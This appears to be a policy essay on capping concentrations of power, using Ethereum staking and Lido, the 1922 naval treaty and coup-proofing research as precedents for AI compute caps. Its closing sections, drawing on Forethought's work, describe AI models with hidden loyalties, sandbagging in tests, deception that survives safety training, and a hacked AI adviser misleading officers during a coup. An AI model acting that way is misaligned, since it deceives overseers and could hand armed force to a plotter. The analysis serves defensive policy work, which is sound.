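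| Attacker's share | Why it is enough | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| More than one third | Everyone else has less than two thirds | Stop new blocks from becoming final |
| 34 percent | 34 plus half of the other 66 makes 67 | Make two conflicting versions final, if the honest votes split evenly |
| More than half | The attacker outvotes everyone else | Block payments and rearrange recent ones |
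| Two thirds | The attacker can make blocks final alone | Rewrite the past as well |

The one-third threshold comes from the two-thirds voting rule. Suppose a block needed a fraction f of the votes to become final. An attacker with slightly more than 1 − f of the stake could prevent this. Two conflicting blocks would need 2f of the votes to become final, so validators with at least 2f − 1 of the stake would have to vote for both. If f were 60 percent, validators with only 20 percent of the stake could make conflicting blocks final by voting twice. If f were 75 percent, slightly more than 25 percent could stop the network from making blocks final. At two thirds, each attack takes about a third of the stake, and any other fraction would make one of them possible with less.

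Ethereum also makes these attacks expensive. If validators with 40 of every 100 ether stop voting, the software gradually drains their deposits. Once they are down to 30, the other validators' 60 ether is two thirds of the remaining 90, and blocks become final again. Validators that vote for both versions leave proof of it, and if a third of the stake does so at once, the software destroys their deposits.

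Ethereum users' main defence against an attacker with a majority of the stake is to agree on a version of the record that removes the attacker's validators or destroys their deposits. Reaching agreement would be messy, since some honest people would lose money. But it gives users a remedy that a compute regulator lacks, because staked coins lose their value if everyone else ignores them, while AI chips keep working.

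The thresholds don't guarantee that smaller holders are harmless. *Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2024) describes an attack that causes honest validators to be penalized for inactivity even when they follow the rules. An attacker with 29.6 percent of the stake could eventually wipe out the honest validators' rewards. A cap set just under a third would leave little safety margin for discoveries like this.

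### The case for and against limiting Lido

Lido lets people stake any amount of ether. It passes their deposits to professional operators who run the validators, and gives the depositors a token, stETH, that they can sell or borrow against. In May 2022 Lido had slightly over 30 percent of all staked ether. Shapovalov opened Lido's own debate with a forum post, *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*, and wrote there that prominent members of the Ethereum community wanted a limit on any one staking service, with suggestions ranging from 15 to 33 percent.

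If every service were at the proposed limit, the number that would have to act together to pass each threshold would be:

| Limit on each service | To pass one third | To pass one half | To pass two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 22 percent | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 percent | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, was the strongest supporter of a limit. In *The Risks of LSD* (2022), where LSD stands for "liquid staking derivatives", he argued that a large service can make separate operators act as one. Holders of Lido's governance token, LDO, vote on which operators to admit or remove, so they could order operators to block certain payments and expel any that refused.

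Ryan thought an automatic rule would fail too. Suppose the software expelled operators whose earnings were more than 10 percent below average. If half the operators raised their earnings from 100 to 130 by manipulating blocks, the average would rise to 115, and the software would expel the honest half for earning 13 percent less than that. Ryan advised investors not to put money into any service with more than 25 percent of the stake.

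Supporters of a limit also worried that someone could buy control of Lido. According to Shapovalov's summary, a vote required a turnout of only 5 percent of the billion LDO tokens. Buying that many would have cost about $60 million at the May 2022 price, while Lido held about $10 billion of other people's ether.

Opponents replied that a limit would send depositors to exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, which directly control their validators and are easier for governments to pressure. Rocket Pool, a more decentralised competitor, had room for only about 2,500 more ether, or three days of Lido's new deposits. Shapovalov wanted to limit the token holders' power over Lido rather than Lido's size. Others objected to relying on companies' goodwill. The analyst Ryan West told Blockworks that if the only answer is to beg services to limit themselves, the problem lies in Ethereum's design.

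Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, suggested a compromise in which any service with more than 15 percent of staking would keep raising its fee until enough customers left to bring it back under that level. A participant in Lido's debate calculated that this might be profitable. Lido took 10 percent of staking rewards as a fee and kept 3 percentage points of that for its own treasury. If its share of staking fell from 30 to 15 percent, the treasury could earn as much as before by keeping 6 points, which would raise the total fee to 13 percent. This approach would work badly for compute, because higher prices from a dominant owner are one of the harms a cap is meant to prevent.

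### The vote and what happened afterwards

Lido's token holders voted from 24 June to 1 July 2022 on whether to limit its growth in any way. A yes would have led to a second vote on how to do so, according to The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance*. About 8 percent of all tokens were voted, and 99.81 percent of those opposed a limit, according to Neuder's *Magnitude and direction of Lido attack vectors* (2023). That is about 80 million tokens voted, with around 150,000 in favor of a limit.

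The vote is weak evidence of what Ethereum's users wanted, because the hundred largest wallets held about 95 percent of the tokens. Token holders owned part of a growing business, so they had an obvious reason to vote against shrinking it. Some may also have sincerely feared the exchanges more than Lido.

According to Blockworks' *Did Lido fly too close to the sun?*, Lido's share later reached 31.76 percent. It was still over a quarter in June 2025. Buterin put it at about 24 percent in December 2025, and BlockEden.xyz's *The Liquid Staking Time Bomb* (2026) put it at 24.2 percent in February 2026. One supporter of a limit had predicted in 2022 that without a limit, Lido would almost certainly become more dominant and might reach 50 or even 85 percent.

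Lido's share of staked ether fell from nearly a third to about a quarter without a cap, which is the best evidence in the Lido case against imposing one. But staked ether is unusually easy to move. Depositors can sell their stETH at any time and have been able to withdraw their ether since 2023, and one service's validators do the same job as another's. A developer that has built its software around one cloud company's chips would find it much harder to switch providers.

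### One owner with many identities

A cap on one operator's share of a blockchain is hard to enforce because the software can measure coins and computing power but cannot identify who owns them. Neuder estimated that each of Lido's operators ran about 10,000 validators, which together held 320,000 ether. Ethereum's software treats each validator as a separate participant, even when one operator runs them all.

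This does not harm the voting, because splitting a stake does not create extra votes. But if the software penalised any participant above 22 percent, an owner with 40 percent could divide its coins between two accounts with 20 percent each and vote exactly as before. A mining pool could likewise send half its miners to a second pool under another name. The penalty would fall only on large owners honest enough to use one identity. Even outsiders who study the accounts can struggle to add up one owner's holdings. In 2023 Neuder could only estimate Coinbase's share at between 10 and 15 percent, although Coinbase is a well-known public company.

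A cap can work if someone knows who the operators are and controls what they receive. After one of Lido's operators incurred a penalty on Ethereum in April 2023, token holders voted to limit that operator to 5,800 validators, according to Goverland, which tracks such votes. Lido could enforce the limit because it hands out the deposits, but it could not stop the operator from running validators for someone else.

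A compute regulator could track chips from the few companies that make them, but it would also have to find out who controls each buyer, because a company at its limit could set up apparently unrelated firms to buy more.

### Whether Lido counts as one operator

Pools create the opposite problem, since many independent owners may follow one organisation's instructions. Lido had 31 operators in October 2023, and the largest ran 1.18 percent of all staked ether. Lido would easily comply with any of the proposed limits if the cap applied to each operator, but it would exceed the 15 and 22 percent limits even today if the cap applied to the whole service.

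In December 2025, while making a wider case for spreading technology, Buterin argued that Lido's 24 percent of staked ether is less dangerous than the same share held by a single actor. Lido divides its stake among many operators, and depositors can veto decisions by its token holders.

Some arithmetic supports him. If Coinbase had 15 percent of the stake and Lido had 24, together they could stop blocks from becoming final, which takes more than a third of the stake. But Coinbase would need more than 18 of Lido's 24 points, so the attempt would fail if operators with a quarter of Lido's stake refused to join. If Coinbase had only 10 percent, it would need nearly every Lido operator. An exchange with 24 percent, by contrast, could commit its whole share on one executive's order.

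The argument is weaker if the token holders can make operators obey. Neuder calculated that an operator earned about 640 ether a year from Lido, or roughly $1 million at the time, which gives it a good reason to avoid expulsion. A small share of the tokens can decide an operator's future. According to DefiLlama, holders cast about 54 million tokens in a May 2026 vote on whether the operator Pier Two should keep its role. That was just over 5 percent of the total.

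Token holders would find it hard to do this quickly. The operators hold the keys that control their validators' votes, and replacing many validators would be very slow because Ethereum makes them queue to leave and join. Depositors could withdraw in the meantime. Lido also approved the depositors' veto in June 2025, though the vote barely reached the required turnout, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025).

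Ryan had already objected that depositors are not the same people as Ethereum's users, and might accept a rule that blocks some users' payments if it did not reduce their own earnings. He also expected harmful changes to come in steps too small to alarm enough depositors into leaving. Neuder shared this second worry and rated the token holders' gradual influence over Ethereum as the most serious danger he examined, at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for openly coercing operators. He stressed that the scores were subjective.

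Independent operators can also depend on the same services. Many validators get their blocks through relays, which pass on blocks assembled by specialist firms. According to Lido's documentation, any five members of a seven-person committee can change the list of relays that Lido proposes to all its operators. If every relay on the list excluded certain payments, operators that used only those relays would exclude them too.

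Buterin's argument is therefore stronger for a sudden attack than for slow pressure. Lido's present share is a weak test of it, because 24 percent would not cross any of Ethereum's thresholds even if every operator obeyed. Control of a cloud company with 24 percent of the world's compute would not be divided among operators in this way, since its data-centre managers cannot lock headquarters out of the machines. A regulator could reasonably allow a higher limit for a group whose members control their own chips, but it would have to check who can expel members and how quickly members can leave.

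## The Washington Naval Treaty and caps between states

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships. No court or regulator could enforce it, yet the battleship limits held for more than a decade. The treaty is the closest precedent for a compute cap that governments might agree on. However, it did not cap the total tonnage of smaller warships, and much of the rivalry shifted to building those.

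### What the treaty limited

The main limits applied to capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the largest warships of the time. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate totals.

| | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Cap on capital ships (tons) | 35,000-ton ships the cap allows | Cap on aircraft carriers (tons) |
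|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | about 218,000 | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | about 180,000 | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

These were absolute caps, but because every major naval power had one, they also fixed the ratio between the fleets. Britain and France started well above their caps and were to reach them by retiring old ships. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a capital ship for ten years, and after that a country could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old.

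The treaty also blocked several ways a country could keep extra warships as foreign or merchant ships. A country could not build an oversized warship for a foreign navy, take over a ship it was building for another country if war broke out, or give or sell its warships to other navies. In peacetime, it could strengthen the decks of merchant ships but could not otherwise prepare them to carry guns.

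### Why five governments accepted unequal limits

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships, scrap specific ships he listed, and keep their fleets at a fixed ratio. The United States and Japan had large naval building programmes under way, and Britain was preparing to respond. The historian John Maurer explains the governments' motives in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

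The American programme would have produced the strongest battle fleet in the world by the mid-1920s, but it faced growing opposition at home. President Warren Harding wanted to make an offer so generous that, if other countries refused it, Congress would pay for the ships. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted to cut spending. His own navy projected that the United States could win an all-out race, so equality with the Americans was better for Britain than second place.

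Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half full-size battleships. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, so an American fleet that crossed the ocean would have no strong base near Japan. Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, also saw that the treaty would shrink the fleet that most threatened his country, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, and the cables confirmed press reports of what Japan would want in exchange for accepting 60 percent.

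France asked for as many battleships as Japan and more than Italy. It could not afford to build them and had no large programme to bargain away, so it gave in on battleships. But it refused to accept any limit on the total for smaller warships.

Hughes's plan would also have scrapped the Mutsu, a powerful Japanese battleship that was nearly finished. Japan insisted on keeping it and got an exception. To preserve the ratio, the United States then completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

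### What the treaty stopped

The treaty listed by name the ships that navies had to give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, refers to this list. The table shows how many ships the three largest navies had to give up immediately.

| | Completed ships | Ships under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 |
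| British Empire | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 10 | 14 |

Each navy had six months to remove the guns and other essential equipment from the completed ships it was giving up, so that they were unfit for war, and another year to finish scrapping them. Most of these American ships were over 15 years old, so the cancelled ships mattered more. Maurer points out that cancelling new ships contradicts a common theory of arms control, the theory that governments give up old weapons and protect new ones. Each country could, however, turn two of the condemned ships into aircraft carriers, as the United States did with the Lexington and the Saratoga.

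Historians generally agree that the limits reduced military spending, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because governments exhausted by the First World War would have made some of the cuts anyway. To give a sense of the sums involved, a British admiral estimated in 1919 that the Pacific fleet he recommended, with 16 capital ships, would cost £14 million a year to run.

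### The move to cruisers

Countries could build as many other warships as they liked, each up to 10,000 tons and carrying 8-inch guns. Navies soon began building cruisers of that size. A country that gave up one battleship could build three of these cruisers with the same tonnage, and none of them would count against its allowance. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines partly to compensate for their low battleship ratios.

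A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to limit cruisers and failed. The Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratio to cruisers, but the British wanted 70 of them because they had a worldwide empire to defend. The dispute showed that two countries can accept equal numbers of one weapon and still need very different numbers of another.

The London treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also banned new battleships until the end of 1936, except to replace ships lost by accident, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan again demanded 70 percent of American tonnage. The compromise gave it 69.75 percent in these smaller classes overall, but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have 72.2 percent in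 that class in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

The move to cruisers weakened the treaty but didn't cancel its benefits. Maurer considers the cruiser race much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

### Cheating and withdrawal

The 1922 treaty provided for no inspections. Governments had to tell each other when they started a new capital ship or carrier, and report its tonnage, length, width and draft (how deep the hull sits in the water). Those dimensions give a rough check on a ship's weight, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide with a draft of 18 feet, whose hull fills half the box formed by those dimensions, displaces 351,000 cubic feet of seawater. At 35 cubic feet to the ton, it weighs about 10,000 tons. If it actually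 sits two feet deeper, it weighs about 11,100. A foreign officer who saw it in harbour could not easily tell whether the extra depth came from a heavier ship or from fuel, which the treaty left out of the official tonnage.

Japan and Italy built heavy cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit, and British officials complained that the Americans had modernised their battleships more than the treaty allowed. Such cheating could add perhaps a tenth to a ship's weight, but a navy could hardly hide a whole battleship for the years it took to build.

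Japan left the treaty openly, giving notice in December 1934. The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any country could end it for everyone on that date by giving two years' notice. Japan's navy had been divided since 1922 between supporters and opponents of the limits. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the opponents in 1930 to accept the London compromise, but a gunman shot him later that year, and the opponents gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Japan now demanded equality with Britain and the United States. When they refused, its delegates walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936.

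The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes binding limits on AI, argues that the treaty favoured whoever was willing to abandon it, because the others had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The evidence for this is mixed. The other powers had two years' warning, and Congress had already approved more than a hundred ships in 1934. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the limits also led American admirals to rethink their carriers and submarines, while Japan spent too much on giant battleships. Maurer argues more convincingly that Britain and the United States should have taken the treaty's collapse as a signal to rearm, and that they lost time trying to save it.

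### Whether the treaty changed anything

Bruce Berkowitz, a critic of arms control whose work Maurer discusses, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters and legislators would not have paid for a battleship race anyway. The strategist Colin Gray concludes more broadly that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

Maurer replies that an agreement was far from inevitable. Britain had tried and failed to get one in 1919, and by early 1921 its government had reluctantly decided to build warships if another attempt failed. Most officials expected any treaty to let the Americans finish their programme, and expected Britain and Japan to build in response. He also argues that timing mattered, because a year later several American ships would have been more than half finished and much harder to give up.

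Maurer is more convincing about the 1920s. The treaty cancelled ships that would have changed the naval balance within a few years, so it did more than record the existing one. It also gave Japan a better ratio than an unlimited race probably would have, and Hamaguchi warned that Japan could not win such a race. But Berkowitz is right that the treaty depended on governments wanting to spend less. By the mid-1930s many governments thought military spending would revive their economies, and Japan was expanding in China. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* fairly calls the result a truce in the contest for the Pacific. A truce of more than a decade is still worth having, unless one side uses it to prepare better than the other.

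### Which conditions AI data centres meet

The naval limits held without an enforcer because rivals could count each other's battleships, had time to respond to new ones, and preferred the agreed ratio to the arms race they expected without it. AI data centres only partly meet the first of these conditions, and they meet the other two less well.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. To hide a million H100-equivalents in these smaller sites, a country would need more than a hundred of them, and it would also need to obtain the chips. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but existing ones are harder to locate. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to their owners, but located the buildings housing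 only 15 percent. Its search covered only large sites, so a government inspectorate could do better.

These gaps matter less for a cap on a country's total compute than for a ban on dangerous training runs. A few thousand hidden chips would barely change a country's share of the world total, but they might be enough for a banned run if better algorithms kept reducing the compute it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as that amount falls. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, which countries under a cap might turn to as navies turned to cruisers in the 1920s.

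The R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters does not measure its ability. A compute cap would count chips instead, though the number of chips is also only loosely related to ability. But tonnage was an imperfect measure of a ship's fighting power too, since modernisation could improve it, and navies still bargained over tonnage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects more strongly that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons. A country that gave up a battleship lost little else, whereas one that gives up a data centre may also lose medical research and commercial services.

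Mixed use also makes inspection more sensitive. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare partly because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing might learn a developer's methods or see military work. Counting the chips would reveal less, which is an advantage of capping a country's total instead of restricting how it uses them. A count would still reveal how much compute a rival could mobilise.

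Rivals would have much less time to respond to a violation of a compute cap than they had with battleships. If a navy with 15 battleships secretly started another, and its rival noticed after six months and immediately started a matching one, the first navy would be ahead by one ship, or 7 percent, for about six months. If two countries had equal compute under a cap, and one secretly resumed growing at the recent world rate of 3.3 times a year, it would have 1.8 times as much as the other after six months. Growth on that scale would be hard to conceal, but even a short delay in noticing or responding could put the other country at a serious disadvantage.

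An acceptable ratio is probably the hardest condition to meet. A freeze at late-2025 levels would leave all Chinese companies together with about 7 percent of the computing power of the five largest American owners. Japan had thought 60 percent of the American fleet too little. Equality would require the United States to give up nearly all of its lead. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else while it catches up. Japan's example suggests a weaker country may accept less than equality if it expects to do worse in an open race and gets something else in return, as Japan did with the limits on Pacific bases. For China, that might be access to advanced chips.

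The leading country also has to prefer a limit to continuing the race. In 1922, a lead in battleships would not have stopped other countries from building their own later. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might become permanent, which would give the leading country little reason to stop. He suggests a more modest agreement in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. The naval treaty had similar rules that required countries to report new ships and give notice of withdrawal, but it also imposed a cap.

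A cap between states would leave each government free to decide who controlled the compute inside its borders. One company, or one president, could control a country's whole allotment without breaking the agreement. The cap could even encourage such concentration, because a government with a fixed national total would have to ration chips among its companies. Rationing gives officials and companies the same opportunity to trade favours as case-by-case merger reviews do.

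## Dividing armed force and AI suppliers to prevent coups

Many rulers who feared their own soldiers have kept several armed forces under separate command, so that none could seize the state alone. Studies of this practice, which political scientists call counterbalancing, are the most direct evidence on whether dividing a resource prevents a power seizure, because the owners of banks and power stations rarely try to overthrow governments. Rival forces seem to make coups more likely to fail, but it is less clear that they deter attempts. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends a similar division for AI, with governments buying military AI from several developers so that no single developer could turn the armed forces against the state.

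### How rival forces stop a coup

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts almost three dozen such attempts in the last decade of that period. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

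A ruler can counterbalance the army with a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a militia or a secret police, as long as the force has a separate chain of command. In Gabon in 2019, interior troops and the national gendarmerie helped defeat a coup attempt led by a lieutenant, as Jin notes in *Coup-proofing* (2024).

A rival force might make a coup harder to arrange, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Its members might also fight the plotters, because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. De Bruin (2018) compared these explanations in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. She found that resistance mattered more than coordination problems.

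Madison thought rivals needed a personal motive to resist one another. Presidential guards had one because they had jobs and status to defend, but a compute cap would not by itself give one to the companies it divides.

Researchers measure counterbalancing in several ways. Simply counting forces gives a guard of 500 the same weight as an army of 100,000. A common alternative calculates the effective number of forces as 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …), where s₁, s₂ and so on are each force's share of all soldiers. The same calculation converts an HHI into a number of equal firms. By this measure, an army with 80 percent of the soldiers and a guard with 20 percent count as about 1.5 forces, while two equal forces count as 2.

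De Bruin looked instead at what each force could do. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that she used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record how security forces in 110 countries were supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed over fifty years.

### More failed coups, but perhaps as many attempts

De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had divided their forces, but were no less common. Jonathan Powell's 2012 study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, concluded instead that dividing forces deters coups. According to Jin, Powell found this effect for paramilitary forces but no significant effect from the effective number of ground forces. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found a U-shaped pattern,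 in which attempts became rarer as a country approached two equally strong forces and more common as it divided them further.

| Study | Period | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | 1961–2000 | Fewer with paramilitary forces | Lower with paramilitary forces |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No strong evidence |
| De Bruin | Fifty years | No fewer, and more in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Lower |

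Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. A small guard barely changes the effective number of forces, but it can be decisive if it is close to the president. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader.

The U-shaped pattern is a problem for hard caps. A 20 percent cap guarantees five or more holders, but at least for armies, five may be no safer than two.

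A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In an invented example, the chance of an attempt is 4 percent and half of attempts succeed, so the risk is 2 percent. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, the risk falls to 1.2 percent. But if creating the force also raises the chance of an attempt to 8 percent for a year, the risk that year is 2.4 percent, higher than it was without the force. A rival force could plausibly make a ruler safer in the long run, even if the risk is highest while the force is being created.

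De Bruin thinks a new force can provoke a coup because the army resents it. The type of force also seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Militarised police served the rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba well, and a militia did not save Modibo Keita in Mali. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

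### Whether division is the cause

Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to divide their forces into separate units. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) cites a large study by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer that found more of these units in regimes at higher risk of a coup. An existing threat might therefore explain both a new guard and a coup attempt the next year. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin accepts that her evidence can't rule this out.

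If frightened rulers divide their forces most, simple comparisons will make counterbalancing look less effective at preventing coup attempts than it is. But Jin cites other research that found rulers take such steps when the risk of a coup is falling, perhaps because the army is then less able to retaliate. If so, the same comparisons would make counterbalancing look more effective than it is. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential to whether a dictator can safely divide his forces.

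Other causes could also produce a misleading pattern. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to expect a coup d'état?*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries, in more than three million combinations. Slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence stood out as predictors. Previous coups are a particular problem because they may lead a ruler to create a new guard and make another attempt more likely.

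The finding that rival forces make coups fail is less vulnerable to these problems because it comes from comparing coup attempts, so every ruler faced a real plot. De Bruin also found that an army's strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing or to the success of coups, so strength probably doesn't explain the result. A ruler who can build a loyal guard may still be more secure in other ways, but the case studies add some confidence because they trace who resisted.

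This evidence is a much less certain guide to established democracies. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she says she had never expected anyone to think the book relevant to the United States.

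### The risk of civil war

A force strong enough to resist a coup can also turn it into a longer fight. De Bruin found that coup attempts escalate to civil war more often when the country has an armed force to counterbalance the military, although coup attempts in general are not especially likely to start civil wars. In the Dominican Republic, plotters carried out a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

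Powell found that efforts to prevent coups increase the risk of civil war. His *Leader survival strategies* (2017) explains how this can happen even without a coup attempt. A ruler who fears a coup keeps his most trusted units in the capital and can't send them to fight rebels in the provinces, so the danger depends on how much he fears a coup. In his dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), Powell found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had heavily divided their forces and also faced a high risk of a coup.

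### What changes when machines replace soldiers

Forethought, a research nonprofit, focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. It identifies three ways such AI could make coups easier.

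*AI workforces could be loyal to one leader.* Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders, and AI could replace those people. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during an international crisis. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

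*Models could have hidden loyalties.* A developer's chief executive could tell AI systems to build a new model that secretly serves him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might then buy a model whose loyalty began several generations earlier. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought considers today's deceptions basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would now be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty.

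*A few people could have capabilities that nobody else has.* One developer might pull far ahead of the others, or its executives might keep the best model for themselves. A model secretly loyal to them could deliberately underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. The group could use hacking skills far beyond everyone else's to take over the army's existing weapons.

These dangers weaken the mechanism that De Bruin found most important. A guardsman may resist a coup because he expects to lose his post. A robot has no career to protect, so it will resist only if its developer trained it to refuse unlawful orders or its human commanders tell it to. A second automated force is therefore a counterweight only if at least one of these conditions holds.

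### One supplier or three

Forethought wants several suppliers of autonomous military systems, so that subverting one supplier's products would not be enough for a coup. It calls this "balance of production" and does not propose a percentage cap. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed robots and drones and caps each supplier's share at 40 percent, which requires at least three suppliers. Supplier A provides 3,800 machines, B 3,400 and C 2,800.

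With one supplier, a hidden loyalty could give a plotter all 10,000 machines. Under the cap, one disloyal supplier could give the plotter at most 3,800, and the other 6,200 could oppose those. A plotter who wanted a majority would have to subvert at least two suppliers.

Using more suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is disloyal. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The chance that two or more do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. Compared with relying on one supplier, the government is nearly three times as likely to have some disloyal machines, but only about a seventh as likely to lose most of its machines. The danger from a single plotter is lower still, because two compromised suppliers might serve different people.

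A majority may not be the right threshold. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. If A's machines guard the capital while B's and C's patrol a distant border, A has only 38 percent of the national force but all of the force in the capital. Britain's 35 percent cap on Huawei had a similar gap, because it allowed operators to use the company for every mast in one region. A military cap would need to apply separately in the capital and to each kind of weapon, since 3,800 armed drones could easily defeat 6,200 lightly armed patrol robots.

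The division would also have military drawbacks. De Bruin cites work by Caitlin Talmadge and others showing that efforts to prevent coups can make armies less effective in battle. Machines from three suppliers might coordinate poorly, and the army would have to maintain and update all three systems.

### When separate suppliers fail together

Forethought warns that having several manufacturers is not enough if they all rely on one developer's AI, because that developer could subvert all their products. The table applies this warning to the same 10,000 machines.

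| Arrangement | Machines that one compromise could affect |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 10,000 |
| Three suppliers, separate models | At most 3,800 |
| Three suppliers, but A and B share a base model | 7,200 |
| Three suppliers, one base model | 10,000 |
| Separate models that all need one cloud provider | 10,000 |
| Separate models and cloud providers, one commander | 10,000 |

If all three suppliers start from the same base model with a 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the government is back to a 5 percent chance of losing the whole force. Each supplier would retrain the model for its own machines, which might remove the loyalty. But Forethought cites experiments in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

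A shared cloud provider creates a different danger. If the machines need its data centres to operate, an insider at the provider could switch off B's and C's machines and leave A's 3,800 unopposed. If each machine carries its own model, the provider has less power to affect a battle, though it might still tamper with a model during training or an update. Three competing developers could easily rent from the same company, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute.

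Shared software can cause the same trouble even if every supplier is loyal. If one developer's AI is much better than the rest at military research, it may design most of the weapons, whoever manufactures them. Forethought expects that the AI might reuse code across many designs if work is rushed, so a hacker who found a few flaws could disable some systems and take control of others.

Having several AI suppliers doesn't help much if everyone chooses the same one. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces have several AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. Plotters hack it and use it to tell its users that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so this could stop loyal officers from resisting even though they still command their troops.

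A cap on military suppliers therefore needs to cover the suppliers behind the company named in the contract. The government could apply the 40 percent limit separately to manufacturers, base models and data-centre operators. If suppliers A and B shared a base model, that model would run 72 percent of the force, which is over the limit. The limit would be workable only if at least three base models were good enough to trust with weapons, and the government may find just one or two.

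### Limiting what one person can command

Limiting suppliers doesn't protect a country whose head of state alone can command all 10,000 machines. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This is a hard cap on command rather than ownership, though Forethought doesn't set a number.

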